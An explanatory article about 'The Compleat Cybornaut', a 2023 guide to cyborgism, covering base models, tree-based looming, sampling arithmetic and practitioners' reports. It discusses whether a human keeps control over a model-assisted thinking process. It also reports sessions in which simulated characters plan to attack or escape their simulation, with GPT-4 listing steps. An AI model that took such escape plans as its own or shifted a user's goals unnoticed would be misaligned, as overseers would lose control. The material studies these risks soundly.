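# "The Compleat Cybornaut": a 2023 guide to thinking and writing with language models in alignment research

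## The post, its authors and the research agenda behind it

"The Compleat Cybornaut" is an introductory guide to using language models in AI alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Kanad Chakrabarti (who posts as ukc10014), Arun Jose (Jozdien) and Nicholas Kees Dupuis (NicholasKees) published it on 19 May 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers post much of their work. The guide teaches cyborgism, a practice in which a researcher uses a language model to extend their own thinking but supplies all the goals and direction.

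The guide grew out of AI Safety Camp, where small teams try out a research idea under a lead. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, which covers the 2023 camp, lists Kees as lead of the cyborgism team, Chakrabarti as one of its eleven participants and Jose as an external collaborator. The three wrote for readers who knew little about language models or the theory developed about them on LessWrong. They admitted that cyborgism in early 2023 was mostly speculation, though by people who had spent a lot of time with the models, and hoped the camp would give it a slightly firmer basis.

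The strategy comes from an earlier post, *Cyborgism* (the agenda post), which Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus published in February 2023. Both posts are now in the Alignment Forum's *Cyborgism* sequence. The guide credits janus and Kees with coining the word "cyborgism", but Connor Leahy has the better claim, since they credit him in the agenda post. Leahy is from Conjecture, an alignment company where several people helped develop the ideas.

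### Base models, tuned models and simulators

A language model of the GPT type reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. The text that the model reads at each step is its context, which includes the model's own earlier output as well as the user's words. A mistake in an answer therefore becomes evidence that the document is the kind that contains mistakes, and the model goes on to predict more of them. The maximum context size in May 2023 was 2,048 tokens for GPT-3, up to 32,000 for GPT-4 and 100,000 for Anthropic's Claude.

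A base model has been trained only on this prediction task, using a large and varied body of text, much of it from the web. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce five more questions, because documents that open with a question continue in many different ways. Companies turn base models into products such as ChatGPT by training them further to follow instructions or hold a conversation, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards answers that people rate highly. Chakrabarti, Jose and Kees accept that this tuning makes sense for a consumer product, but they object that it also reduces the variety that a cyborgist wants.

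A model's weights do not change during a session with a user. Only the context shifts its output, sometimes a great deal, so the user steers the model by changing the context.

janus proposed a way of thinking about all this in "Simulators", which LessWrong's *Simulator Theory*, the forum's index page for the subject, dates to September 2022. On this view a base model resembles a law of physics for text. The text so far is the state of a small world, the model gives the odds for the next state, and repeated sampling makes that world run forward. Characters who turn up in the text, such as a detective or a helpful assistant, are simulacra. A simulacrum can have goals and plans. The simulator that runs it need not have any, in the way that gravity has no opinion about where a ball should land.

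Early critics of the simulator view included Ryan Greenblatt, in "Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame", and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators". Some people thought that calling the models predictors involved fewer doubtful claims. "The Compleat Cybornaut" replies that no frame simple enough to keep in mind can be strictly accurate about systems this complicated, and that the simulator frame is worth using only if it helps a person guess how a model will behave. Someone who guesses better by thinking about predictors should do that instead. In the comments, janus objected to treating the two views as rivals. A predictor gives the odds for one step, and repeatedly sampling from those odds and feeding the result back in produces a simulation. janus therefore thought that anyone who properly understands prediction plus sampling already understands the simulator.

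That seems right, but it leaves a problem for the larger project. "The Compleat Cybornaut" says that its frames are not competing claims about what the models are. Yet Kees and janus state in the agenda post that base models are simulators and not agents, where an agent is a system that selects actions in pursuit of a goal with little human help. Their safety argument depends on this being true, and not just an evocative way to picture the models.

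### The argument for supplying what the model lacks

The agenda post appeared shortly after OpenAI published an alignment plan that relied on handing more and more of the research to AI systems, with people mostly overseeing them. Kees and janus thought the plan was unimaginative as well as risky. They suggest that an automated research assistant resembles the first automobiles, which were carriages with an engine in place of the horse, because it keeps the existing research process and puts a machine in one of the human roles. Base models are poorly suited to those roles. The post names four things they lack and later presents the absence of each as a strength.

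| What a base model lacks | Where the lack comes from | The same trait as a strength |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Text unfolds by learned rules of language, and nothing pulls it back towards a target | The model will continue any line of thought that a person starts |
| Long-term coherence | The context is finite, and each error invites further errors | A change of context gives a completely fresh look at a problem |
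| Grounding in reality | The model knows about the present situation only what the prompt contains, even for today's date | It reasons readily from false or impossible premises, in almost any voice |
| Robustness | Small deviations compound as the text grows | Its rare best outputs can be far better than its typical ones |

An engineer who wants an assistant will try to fix the weaknesses in the left-hand column. Kees and janus object that a dangerous autonomous agent is missing the same things, so every fix brings one closer. They expect that without coordination, humanity will eventually lose control of its future to such an agent. Until the fixes work, the assistant is a poor substitute for a person and useful only for narrow tasks. Once they do, a system that threatens everyone is probably not far behind, which leaves little time to benefit from the assistant. The tuning involved also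 immediately narrows what a person can draw out of the model.

Their alternative is to leave the model as it is and have a person provide the goals, long-term memory, knowledge of the real situation and quality control. Quality control shows most clearly why variety might be useful. A researcher looking for an idea can keep the best output and discard the rest, whereas a company whose chatbot talks to millions of people has to worry about its worst answers. If the quality of drafts is normally distributed, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so doubling the standard deviation doubles the gain. This works only if somebody reads all ten and can tell which is best.

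A weakness of this argument is that OpenAI was already filling in the missing pieces for its own commercial reasons, as the agenda post acknowledges, and it is unclear how much a few alignment researchers could delay that work by declining to join in. But the case for using base models differently would hold even if abstaining slowed nobody down.

### Why not simply ask questions or give orders?

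Most people who use a language model ask it a question or tell it to do something, and neither sounds much like building an agent. Kees and janus address this with an older classification from the writer Scott Alexander, in which an agent pursues a built-in goal, a genie carries out an order and then waits for the next, and an oracle answers a question and then waits.

A good genie needs every skill an agent needs, because it also acts in the world, though it waits for orders first. To answer hard questions well, an oracle has to try to be correct, whereas a base model merely continues the document. It also has to break a question into parts without losing track of it, know the current facts and avoid frequent mistakes. These are the same four missing pieces. Kees and janus therefore see an oracle as something like an agent in a box with a narrow slot to the outside. Even if the box holds,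 the research behind the oracle would help someone else build an agent without a box.

In practice, the difference is who makes the intermediate decisions. Suppose a researcher wants to find the flaws in a proposal. If they use the model as an oracle, it decides which flaws matter and which to follow up, then returns a finished list. A cyborgist would start writing a critical discussion of the proposal, have the model generate several versions of the next paragraph, choose one, perhaps add half a sentence, and continue from there. janus's tool for this, Loom, displays the continuations as a branching tree. "The Compleat Cybornaut" also warns that an oracle might have some hidden agent-like traits, whereas a cyborgist keeps correcting the model's course.

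The guide mainly takes this division of labour and the preference for base models from the agenda post. It adds working advice and is less strict, accepting the use of a base model to explore and a tuned one to develop the best ideas. Kees and janus had given reasons to avoid tuned models, though they too conceded that these have their uses. The guide also warns that without good tools and habits, a person with a base model might get much less done than an autonomous agent would, because the person becomes the bottleneck.

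### Three ways to fail

Kees and janus list three ways the agenda could go wrong. The simplest is that it might not speed up alignment research enough to matter. They concede that much of the evidence is anecdotal, and they worry about spending years on tools that nobody needs.

Cyborgism might also improve AI capabilities directly. Usefulness and agency tend to rise together, which the post illustrates with a missile. An engineer can improve its shape and aiming apparatus, but wind limits its accuracy until someone adds a computer to correct the course, and the missile then does some of its own steering. Cyborgism creates a similar temptation. Every choice a person makes while guiding a model is data about good guidance, and sooner or later someone will want to train a system on those choices so that the person no longer has to make them.

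Kees and janus worry most about the third danger, that researchers trying to make AI more powerful could adopt the same tools. They suggest avoiding public demonstrations and ready-to-use tools, then keeping the work closed if that isn't enough, and abandoning a direction if the risk grows too great. They also recognize that these barriers work best when the tools reach few people, which limits the good the tools can do. Three months later, the guide departed from the earlier post's caution by publicly explaining the method to beginners and naming software they could try.

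### Who steers

The agenda post rests its safety case on the claim that the person is in control because "the human is the only one steering", and not just because the person is the most powerful part of the system. It argues that an agent's preferences influence a train of thought at critical points, and that these influences add up because they all push in the same direction. A base model has no such preferences. It treats the text so far as something that has already happened and predicts what follows, and it never makes a less accurate prediction now to bring about some later result. The human is therefore the only one steering, because only the human has preferences about where the thinking ends up.

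The AI researcher David Krueger raised what he considered the most fundamental objection, that nobody knows how to tell whether a person retains control over the cyborg they become part of. If someone starts without understanding the process, the person might end up in control, the machine part might, or the result might be something in between. Krueger thought only the first outcome was likely to be aligned enough. The authors' side replied in the thread that working out how a person can remain fully in control was the whole point of the project. That is a fair account of the aim, but it implies that they had no test for whether a person was still in control. Another commenter suggested that the cyborg was more likely to fail by developing goals that neither part had at the start, but was fairly optimistic overall, reasoning that a person paired with a model that isn't an agent can go wrong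 only gradually.

janus's own testimony, in an appendix to *Cyborgism*, supports the critics more than one might expect. janus could push the text in any direction by selection alone, without writing a word, but found the nature of this control mysterious, and could fix only so many things at once. Some arithmetic makes the limit clearer. Choosing one of five completions conveys at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits of information, and choosing one of a hundred conveys fewer than 7. A paragraph contains far more than that, and the model supplies the rest. This doesn't refute the claim, since a rudder is small too. But janus also expected the purpose of a piece of writing to change almost every time in the course of producing it. When the goal itself shifts in response to what the model produces, "the only one steering" is at best a loose description.

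A commenter, Flipnash, described losing the boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text, and warned that a model will readily continue a despairing line of thought. janus had experienced the same loss of boundary and had designed interfaces to encourage it, on the principle that a good interface should be invisible. Seeing several completions side by side gave janus some distance because each one then looked arbitrary, though some still had an effect. Another commenter, enthusiastic about the project, concluded that the steering claim captures something important but is false if stated without conditions, since the text the model writes also influences the direction of the thinking.

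Kees and janus list a formal account of agency among the work still to do, because they see a significant risk of building systems in which the person is not the source of the goals. They wanted to design for human control, but in 2023 nobody could check whether a given setup had it.

The guide makes one concrete proposal here, an interface that would read every instruction a researcher sends to a helper AI, look for tasks that call for agent-like behaviour, and ask the researcher to confirm before a risky one joins the queue. A stricter version would alert managers or regulators when someone knowingly sends dangerous requests to a powerful model. It might also have to look across many users and models, because tasks that are harmless one at a time could add up to something nobody planned, such as several copies of a model coordinating with each other.

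This screen is a sensible check on delegation, but it would need a working definition of agent-like behaviour, which the agenda post leaves open. It also doesn't answer Krueger's objection, because it examines what the person sends to the model, and the influence that worried Krueger can just as well come from the model, through text that changes what the person wants.

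## How to steer a base model through a tree of completions

Running a language model five times on the same text usually produces five different continuations, called completions. Most writing tools show only one, but janus's Loom keeps them all as branches of a tree and lets the user continue from any of them. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) set out the design in *Multiversal views on language models* after testing prototypes on GPT-3 for several months. Other programmers have since written similar tools, and users call the practice looming.

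### One session

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a plan to have one AI system check another's code might fail. They use a Loom-type tool to write a page that reads like a workshop transcript. It has a title, a line introducing two engineers, the first engineer's account of the plan with one solid objection to it, and finally the second engineer's name followed by a colon. They ask for eight completions of about 80 tokens each. The tool sends the text and settings to the model and shows the eight results as branches under the prompt.

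The researcher reads all eight completions. Three repeat the first objection in other words, two change the subject to budgets, one turns into a list of conference sponsors, and one is fluent but wrong. The last suggests that the checker will miss exactly the errors it would have made itself, because both systems learned from the same code. The researcher picks that one, deletes a closing sentence that cites an invented study, types "We could test this by" and asks for more completions from there.

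The deletion keeps the model from building on the invented study. If the thread stops being useful five steps later, the researcher can return to an earlier branch, or edit an old passage and regenerate everything below it. The programmer socketteer's *loom*, the public code for the tool, also has commands to split, merge and bookmark branches and to save the whole tree as a file. Reynolds and McDonell added notes outside the tree after noticing that users kept a separate file open for passages they liked.

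### Writing the prompt

A plain request to list the plan's flaws would have worked with a tuned model, but a base model might reply with more questions. According to *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a base model stays more coherent when the prompt demonstrates the behaviour the user wants, for example by quoting a historical figure who says something like the hoped-for answer. In the workshop transcript, the first engineer's objection demonstrates how specific an objection should be.

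One of the guide's authors found that dialogue worked particularly well. This is one person's experience, but there is a plausible reason for it. A name followed by a colon limits what can come next more than a paragraph of an essay does, because the named character has to speak and will probably respond to the previous speaker.

Chakrabarti, Jose and Kees also suggest getting a language model to help write the prompt. They think people generally write with worse style than the models do, and reveal things through word choice and rhythm without noticing. A base model tends to continue a clumsy opening clumsily. But a prompt drafted by a chatbot will sound like one, and the base model may well continue in that voice. Someone who chose a base model to avoid that voice would do better to generate several openings with the base model and pick one.

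After the opening, the user can steer only by choosing branches, or can also add text along the way, as the researcher did with "We could test this by". Adding text gives the user much more control. Those five words turn the discussion from complaints to experiments, which might have taken many rounds of selection. But they also make the result less surprising, and surprise was part of the reason for using a base model.

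The interface affects which of these a person does. Reynolds and McDonell found that when a tool made it easy to generate text but fairly hard to edit or rearrange it, users became passive and relied almost entirely on what the model wrote. They thought this was fun and useful for exploring alternatives quickly, but they wanted ideas to flow both ways between user and model. The finding matters especially for cyborgism because its safety case depends on the person doing the steering, and a tool that makes editing awkward can apparently weaken that.

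None of this advice replaces knowledge of the subject. The researcher in the example had to recognise that the study was invented and that one fluent completion was wrong. The guide openly acknowledges this, and its authors consider it closer to an advantage than a flaw because they want people to keep doing the planning and checking. The AI Safety Camp team hoped to build a library of prompts for particular fields, so that experts in those fields could get useful results without hours of experimenting.

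### Why choosing a branch steers the model

Pruning means choosing which branches to continue and abandoning the rest. It steers the model in two ways, although the weights stay fixed.

The first method is to generate several continuations and select the best. If one continuation in ten contains a useful idea, five samples have a 41% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9⁵), and ten samples have a 65% chance. *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, an essay about text adventures that run on GPT-3, gives a lower estimate of roughly one good output in 20, with the other 19 ranging from mediocre to atrocious. At that rate, ten samples have only a 40% chance of including a good one, and a person would need 45 samples for a 90% chance.

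Statisticians have a name for drawing samples and throwing away those that fail a test: rejection sampling. The samples that survive follow the original distribution restricted to the cases that pass, so

P(text | passes) = P(text) / P(passes)

for every text that passes, and zero for the others. janus's term for looming is "manual iterative rejection sampling". The description is exact only if the person is willing to reject all eight completions and ask for eight more. Someone who settles for the best of a bad batch is doing something looser.

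The second effect is that the chosen branch becomes part of the context, so the next eight completions come from a different distribution than if the person had picked the paragraph about budgets. The context doesn't include the rejected branches, so the model can infer the reason for a choice only from the text that was kept. If the reason shows in that text, as it would for someone who always picks the most concrete paragraph, the model will probably continue in the same way. Otherwise, the person has to apply the same test again at every step.

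Selecting among completions step by step can produce text that the model would rarely generate in one pass. Suppose a good argument needs four turns in a row and the model takes each with a probability of 10%. A user would have to generate 10,000 complete arguments on average to find a good one, but only about 40 short completions, ten for each turn, if they stopped after each turn and kept only the right continuation. This assumes that they can recognise the right turn immediately. They may discard a branch that looks dull but would have become interesting three steps later.

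Each choice conveys little information, at most 3 bits with eight branches and less if the choice is predictable, but ten such choices single out one path from about a billion. janus used this kind of control to produce *language ex machina*, an essay that a base model wrote from a single heading with only occasional small edits.

### How many completions, and how random

At the camp, one approach was to generate 5 to 10 completions at each step near the root of the tree, then prune to fewer than three a few levels down. Chakrabarti, Jose and Kees say that this speeds things up and keeps the model focused. With ten completions at each of the first two steps and two at each of the next six, the user reads 32 completions, compared with 80 if every step had ten. Generating more completions early also makes sense because everything below depends on the first choices. But an idea that appears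 in one in ten completions has only a 19% chance of appearing in a sample of two, so deeper in the tree the user mostly relies on the model's typical output being good enough. When a promising branch gets stuck, the guide recommends raising the number of completions or the temperature there.

Temperature controls how strongly the software favours the likeliest tokens. The model gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

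pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. A low T exaggerates the differences between scores and a high T flattens them. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the rounded probabilities are as follows.

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 56% | 29% | 15% |

The guide recommends a temperature from 0.5 to just above 1. Lower settings may make completions more repetitive, and users reported gibberish above 1.5 for most purposes. A real model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given point, and a high temperature raises their combined probability, so 1.5 is riskier than the three-token example suggests. If a higher temperature raises the chance of a nonsensical token at each step from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that a 200-token completion contains at least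 one rises from 18% to 87%, and the model has to continue from any nonsense it produces.

For ChatGPT with GPT-4, users found temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 more useful. Lower settings gave nearly the same text every time, and higher ones gave incoherent text. "The Compleat Cybornaut" attributes the repetition to mode collapse, a model's tendency to give near-identical answers when sampled repeatedly. A temperature of 1.25 would cancel a 1.25-fold increase in all the token scores from tuning, but tuning also changes which tokens score well, and no temperature can reverse that. These figures are rules of thumb from people who used the tools, not measured comparisons, and they may not suit newer models.

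The guide leaves the length of each completion largely to taste. Long completions take more time to read and can end in chaotic formatting, especially in dialogue, but they also give a story room to develop. Reynolds and McDonell proposed a cleverer method called adaptive branching, which takes distinct tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold. Often there is essentially one right next token, to which the model may assign a probability above 99%, and forcing a branch there only produces incoherent text. With adaptive branching, that token passes the threshold alone and the text continues unbranched until several tokens are plausible, when each starts its own branch.

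### What short steps cost

Frequent choices give the person more control, but each request makes the model process the whole context again. With a 1,000-token prompt and a target of 400 new tokens, a single call processes 1,000 prompt tokens. Eight calls that each generate 50 tokens process 1,000, then 1,050, and so on up to 1,350, for a total of 9,400. The guide therefore predicted that users would choose fewer, longer completions if access became scarce or expensive.

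The difference in cost could be very small. OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens for its base model *davinci-002*, so reading 9,400 tokens cost about 1.9 cents and reading 1,000 cost 0.2 cents. The difference matters more with expensive models, long contexts and wide trees.

Prompt caching has since removed much of this extra cost on models that support it. The provider stores its work on the start of a prompt and charges less when another request begins with the same text. This suits a tree because all the branches below a point share the text above it. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price on most Anthropic models. At those rates, with each new piece stored along the way, the eight calls cost as much as reading about 2,500 tokens at full price. On Claude Fable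 5.1, where reading stored text costs a fortieth of the normal price, they cost as much as reading about 1,900. One long call is still cheaper, but by less than the previous factor of nine.

The example's first call would be 24 tokens too short for OpenAI to store, since the minimum on GPT-5.6 and later models is 1,024 tokens. On Amazon's cloud service, the minimum ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens, according to AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference*, and at 4,096 the example would save nothing. Editing text near the top of the tree also loses the savings on everything after it, because that text no longer matches what was stored. The discounts at OpenAI and Anthropic apply to tuned models, so they wouldn't reduce the cost of the half of the work that a cyborgist would do with a base model.

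### Exploring with one model and developing with another

Chakrabarti, Jose and Kees suggest using two models. The user has a base model generate many branches, such as research directions, storylines or questions about a topic, then takes the most promising ones to a tuned model. The base model gives more variety, while the tuned model reasons better, remembers facts better and produces less nonsense.

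"The Compleat Cybornaut" calls this especially tentative, with good reason. As of mid-April 2023, the camp team was exploring with code-davinci-002, which the guide describes as a GPT-3 base model, and refining the results in ChatGPT with GPT-4. These models differ in generation, ability and training data as well as tuning, so if the text improved in the second step, it might just be because GPT-4 was the better model. A fair test would compare the base and tuned versions of one model, but few people had access to GPT-4's base version.

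If the researcher hands over a branch and asks for a finished argument, the tuned model also makes the intermediate decisions, which cyborgism set out to avoid. The researcher makes more of these decisions by continuing to loom with the tuned model, choosing among several short continuations even if they vary less than a base model's.

### Base models and looms in 2026

The guide predicted that companies might release fewer state-of-the-art base models, though open ones such as BLOOM and GPT-J would remain plentiful. The first part began to come true within two months. In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that chat requests made up 97% of its API's GPT usage, and that it had no plans to publicly release new models through the older interface for plain text continuation. It retired its original GPT-3 base models in January 2024 and offered two substitutes, babbage-002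 and davinci-002. Davinci-002 had a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, and OpenAI rated its intelligence as low.

Those two are now gone as well. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed their shutdown date as 28 September 2026 and recommended small tuned models as replacements. By November, OpenAI no longer listed them among the models awaiting shutdown, which suggests that they closed on schedule. The GPT-4 base model never went on general sale. A commenter on the guide said that OpenAI was offering it to a limited group of researchers who study alignment or the risks and impact of AI. The commenter hoped that applicants would report whether they got access.

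The prediction about open models has held up in one sense. *Getting Started with Base Models*, an undated guide from a community site, points newcomers to hosted versions of Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.1 405B, a base model with more than twice as many parameters as GPT-3. It also explains how to run a very small Llama model, an 800-megabyte download, on an ordinary computer. A hosting company can drop a model, as OpenAI did, but users who have downloaded a model can keep using it.

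The tools are easier to find than the models. The guide predicted that users would converge on one public successor to Loom, but they don't seem to have done so. The original code now works with a Llama 3 base model on the user's own machine, and there is also a plugin for the note-taking program Obsidian. Pressing Ctrl and the space bar in the plugin generates several continuations from the cursor and adds them to a tree in the sidebar, according to SourcePulse's *loom by cosmicoptima*. Another developer has been working on *Loom*, a proprietary version for iPhones.

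An open base model may not produce the variety that the method needs. *Getting Started with Base Models* warns that some base models are less useful for direct work because their makers "anneal" them, which usually means finishing the training on a smaller, selected set of text. To check for this, it suggests asking the model for random numbers many times to see whether it keeps giving the same few, or inspecting the probabilities it assigns in conversations between a user and an assistant. It says the Llama models are annealed, including the large one it recommends. It lists only four base models as good: code-davinci-002, which OpenAI has withdrawn; the GPT-4 base model, open only to selected researchers; GPT-2, from 2019; and Gemma 2, which it labels "cursed".

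## What practitioners did with the method and what they reported

Chakrabarti, Jose and Kees expected looming to work best where an unplanned turn does little harm, so they call fiction a variance-friendly domain and scientific papers a variance-hostile one.

The model's continuation usually differs in tone from the user's opening, and because the model builds on its own output, the text drifts further from the prompt as it grows. In a detective story, a parrot that appears from nowhere can become a clue, and the model may continue as if the author had planned it. An invented sample size in a scientific paper has no such use, but the model may still build results on it.

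The boundary isn't sharp. A clumsy passage can spoil a story too. Poetry was surprisingly difficult for the models of 2023, which mostly wrote predictable rhymes. Some non-fiction leaves room for variety, such as the guide's example of moral philosophy, where a researcher may want to see several possible answers.

The guide puts technical alignment research on the hostile side for language models, since there are probably few ways to design an aligned AI, but says they can still help with parts of a research project. It says the models of the time could roughly handle literature reviews, surveys of methods and writing up results, but could not produce good new theories, theorems or experiments. It expects models to help more with governance and ethics, where researchers have to condense and rearrange material from many fields.

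The tasks that the guide classed as feasible in 2023 mostly suited a tuned model, which fits poorly with its case for base models. Ten different drafts should help most when someone needs a new idea, but the guide classed that stage as out of reach. A literature review leaves little room for variation because a reference either exists or doesn't, and according to the guide, the models made things up and had no built-in web access.

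### janus's months with GPT-3

janus's appendix to the agenda post gives the fullest account of the method in use. janus began in the summer of 2020 on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that was then the only public way to use GPT-3, and soon spent hours a day on it. Historical scenes quickly turned to surrealism and horror. The game showed one continuation at a time and each retry took 15 seconds, so janus built a web app that ran many copies of the game and displayed up to a dozen continuations side by side. The writing improved so much that janus was at times almost convinced the company had changed the model, though it had not. This is the closest the appendix comes to a before-and-after comparison, but janus had also had more practice by then.

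janus usually generated fewer than five completions at a step, but sometimes upwards of 100, and made the next choice within a paragraph or so. The largest tree came to about 10,000 pages and its longest branch to about 300, so even the longest continuous text in it used only 3% of the material. For alignment work, janus put concepts into stories, comment threads or instruction manuals and let the model continue them. Other sessions produced arguments with simulated researchers, or comment sections for posts that janus hadn't published yet.

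janus wrote that GPT-3 had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research, because the model was too weak and the research is hard. It hadn't even helped much with writing "Simulators". But janus claimed to have gained a better understanding of language models. In 2020 janus wrote about why models do better when they reason step by step before answering, about two years before this became widely known. Long sessions also helped janus notice mode collapse. From this janus drew the sweeping conclusion that cyborgism is people's only hope of keeping their understanding level with the frontier of AI.

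The claim about understanding is better supported than most self-reports, because it produced ideas that other people could test. Anyone with access to a base model and its tuned version can sample both repeatedly and see whether one keeps giving the same answer. But the appendix mentions only the hunches that turned out well. It also says that other heavy users of GPT-3 knew about step-by-step reasoning early on, which suggests that hours of close attention may matter more than the tree of completions. Testing this would require giving two groups of researchers the same amount of time with a model, but only one group a loom.

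### Characters who learn that they are simulated

The guide presents cyborgism as a complement to model evaluations, which are tests that try to predict how a model might behave after release, particularly in unfamiliar situations. Some evaluators study a model's internal workings, and others set it tasks and watch what it does. Looming is a form of the second approach. Chakrabarti had planned a worked example for the guide but left it out. The stated reason was to keep the post manageable, but Chakrabarti's *Situational awareness example* (2023), a file of rough session notes, says it was left out because the results weren't conclusive enough.

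Chakrabarti used "situational awareness" to mean that a character in generated text realises they live in a simulation. In AI safety, the term usually means that an AI system has worked out that it is an AI in training or in use. Characters in text from base models often have this kind of realisation about being simulated. janus suspected that inconsistencies in a story can trigger it, for example when a Victorian character pulls out a mobile phone. Chakrabarti also gave a more ordinary explanation, that the training text contains plenty of films, novels and philosophy about simulated worlds.

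Characters who discovered that they were simulated tended to drop the subject, and Chakrabarti wanted to see whether they could work out the implications. The first sessions used Trurl and Klapaucius, robot inventors from stories by the Polish writer Stanislaw Lem. In the prompt, Trurl announces that they are both simulated, and Klapaucius asks for either the most important implication or some mischief to test the simulation's edges.

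Chakrabarti kept four responses. In one, the inventors decide to attack the simulation even though success would destroy everything they know. In another, they propose to work out how it runs and find a way out. A third begins with puns on dark energy, turns into a game with section headings and ends in invented physics. Chakrabarti saw some planning in it at first, but suspected that the ending was basically memorised from Lem's style and that the plan had disappeared.

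For the fourth, Chakrabarti passed text from code-davinci-002 to ChatGPT with GPT-4, following the guide's advice to explore with one model and develop with another. The base model had written a scene in which an audience votes on what the inventors should do next, and 1,083 people choose the sum of the whole numbers up to 162. Chakrabarti added half a sentence about loopholes in the code to push GPT-4 towards software-based ideas. GPT-4 used this addition to explain the vote, suggested that the audience found the sum intriguing, and sent the inventors to investigate it.

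When Chakrabarti asked directly for experiments, GPT-4 listed seven, such as creating paradoxes, overloading the simulation with calculations and changing the flow of time. Chakrabarti then asked how Klapaucius might carry one out with internet access and excellent coding skills. GPT-4 picked travel between dimensions and gave seven steps. Chakrabarti thought these mostly repeated the earlier list and ignored known physics, but considered starting from an existing simulation library one of the few realistic suggestions. In long dialogues, GPT-4 also seemed to run out of material quickly and repeated itself a paragraph at a time until it got a new prompt. The hand-off had made the text tidier but had not produced much of a plan.

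Another set of sessions opened with two characters from a Vernor Vinge novel discussing a lawsuit. Everyone who might have lived in the future is suing the people of the 2020s who designed the AI that wiped out life on Earth. The prompt doesn't mention simulation. Chakrabarti followed whichever branches seemed interesting, well written or semi-coherent. After simulation came up in one or two of them, about six levels down, Chakrabarti tended to expand those. One branch contains an argument for the defence that the plaintiffs shouldn't try to win, because if they won and learned that they were simulated, the simulation would stop and they would die. Chakrabarti liked this argument but thought the model had probably memorised it from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The same branch ends with the characters contradicting each other, in almost identical sentences, about whether people need money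 to be happy.

Chakrabarti describes cyborgism as a form of evaluation by definition, but declined to call these sessions experiments because the word would suggest too much rigour. The second judgement is better, because an evaluator often needs to know how frequently a model does something, and pruning hides this. Suppose 2% of completions mention a simulation. Someone who reads ten at each of six levels has a 70% chance of seeing at least one, and if they continue from it, most of the later text will be about simulation. The notes don't record how many completions Chakrabarti rejected, so nobody can work out the rate from them.

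Looming is better at showing what a model can do, since one good completion can be enough. The evaluator still has to work out how much of the result is due to the person's repeated choices among completions.

### A philosophy essay written with models

Chakrabarti also used the method to write a reply to a 2018 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano asks whether an AI that doesn't share human goals might still be a good successor to humanity. One of his thought experiments is to simulate whole civilisations, test whether they are nice and hand over control to one that passes. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 1)*, which Chakrabarti published with Roman Leventov and Kees in June 2023, describes how the reply came about.

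Chakrabarti ran code-davinci-002 in Bonsai, Conjecture's successor to Loom, and kept the trees wide and shallow. In a deep tree, Christiano's argument would have dropped out of the context, and the model would have been responding mainly to its own output. That can suit a story but is a poor way to reach a consistent argument.

At first the base model discussed the essay in Christiano's voice. Many of the responses were short and clear, though some read like a repetitive parody, and Chakrabarti didn't check them carefully against Christiano's actual views. To get more variety, Chakrabarti had the model simulate a panel that included moral philosophers such as Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, as well as Donna Haraway, who brought the word "cyborg" into feminist theory. The model also suggested further reading. Most of the names were real, but one was "Genersurzenko, V.", and Chakrabarti couldn't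 find a work it credited to the AI pioneer Frank Rosenblatt. The ideas attached to these doubtful references seemed reasonable, so a reader couldn't have spotted the problem from the content alone.

Chakrabarti used GPT-4 for most of the later work. It explained unclear points in Christiano's essay better than Chakrabarti had expected, and with a plugin it could read a comment thread and explain the main disagreement. It broke the essay into as many as 100 questions, then sub-questions, many of them useful but none very surprising after the base model's suggestions. Its summaries of two of Parfit's books seemed passable, but Chakrabarti didn't know the books well enough to judge the summaries. The guide warns that language models "don't cure ignorance". This applies to summaries because they save the most time for people who haven't read the book, and those people can't easily check them.

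Drafting went less well. When Chakrabarti pasted in the whole draft and hoped for comments, the model produced little of interest. It worked better to choose one section and ask how a particular article related to it. GPT-4 sometimes invented facts in a summary to match the rest of the conversation, and Chakrabarti found it hard to get the model to challenge an argument. Chakrabarti thought the person still had to do most of the reasoning and planning, and couldn't say whether the models reduced a researcher's workload, added to the confusion, or both.

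The finished reply is *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, which Chakrabarti posted a week later. Chakrabarti says most of the thinking in it was human and considers this consistent with cyborgism. It is, but it makes the essay weak evidence that the models helped. The essay also contains an error that extensive editing didn't catch, and readers can't tell whether Chakrabarti or GPT-4 wrote it. The essay treats it as axiomatic among longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, that the best universe has the most sentient beings. This is wrong even for total utilitarians, who add up welfare rather than just count beings.

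The liveliest part is an appendix in which GPT-4 rewrites the essay as a contemptuous lecture by Golem XIV, a superintelligent computer from another of Lem's books. Most of the lecture restates the essay in ornate prose, but Golem also accuses people of hypocrisy for grading simulated beings on cooperation while controlling their world, a charge the main text doesn't make. One reader said the appendix made them wonder whether their own attempt at impartial values was still too human-centred. Cyborgists hope model output will make people question their assumptions in this way, though here the output was nearly unedited and came from a tuned model.

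### From the camp projects to Pantheon

The two essays and the guide were one of six projects at AI Safety Camp. According to the camp's summary, most of which GPT-4 wrote, the team also built Scaffold, an app that generates the comments a draft might receive on the Alignment Forum, and Cyberduck, an Obsidian plugin that asks the user questions and finds related research. Some members wrote a post about collective identity for a contest. Simon Celinder tried to steer a large model by blending its output with that of a small fine-tuned one. Peter Hroššo worked on software that searches possible texts for a route to a goal the user sets. His design would do some of the selection that a cyborgist does by hand, which moves towards the automation that the agenda post warned about. The summary doesn't report how well any of the tools worked.

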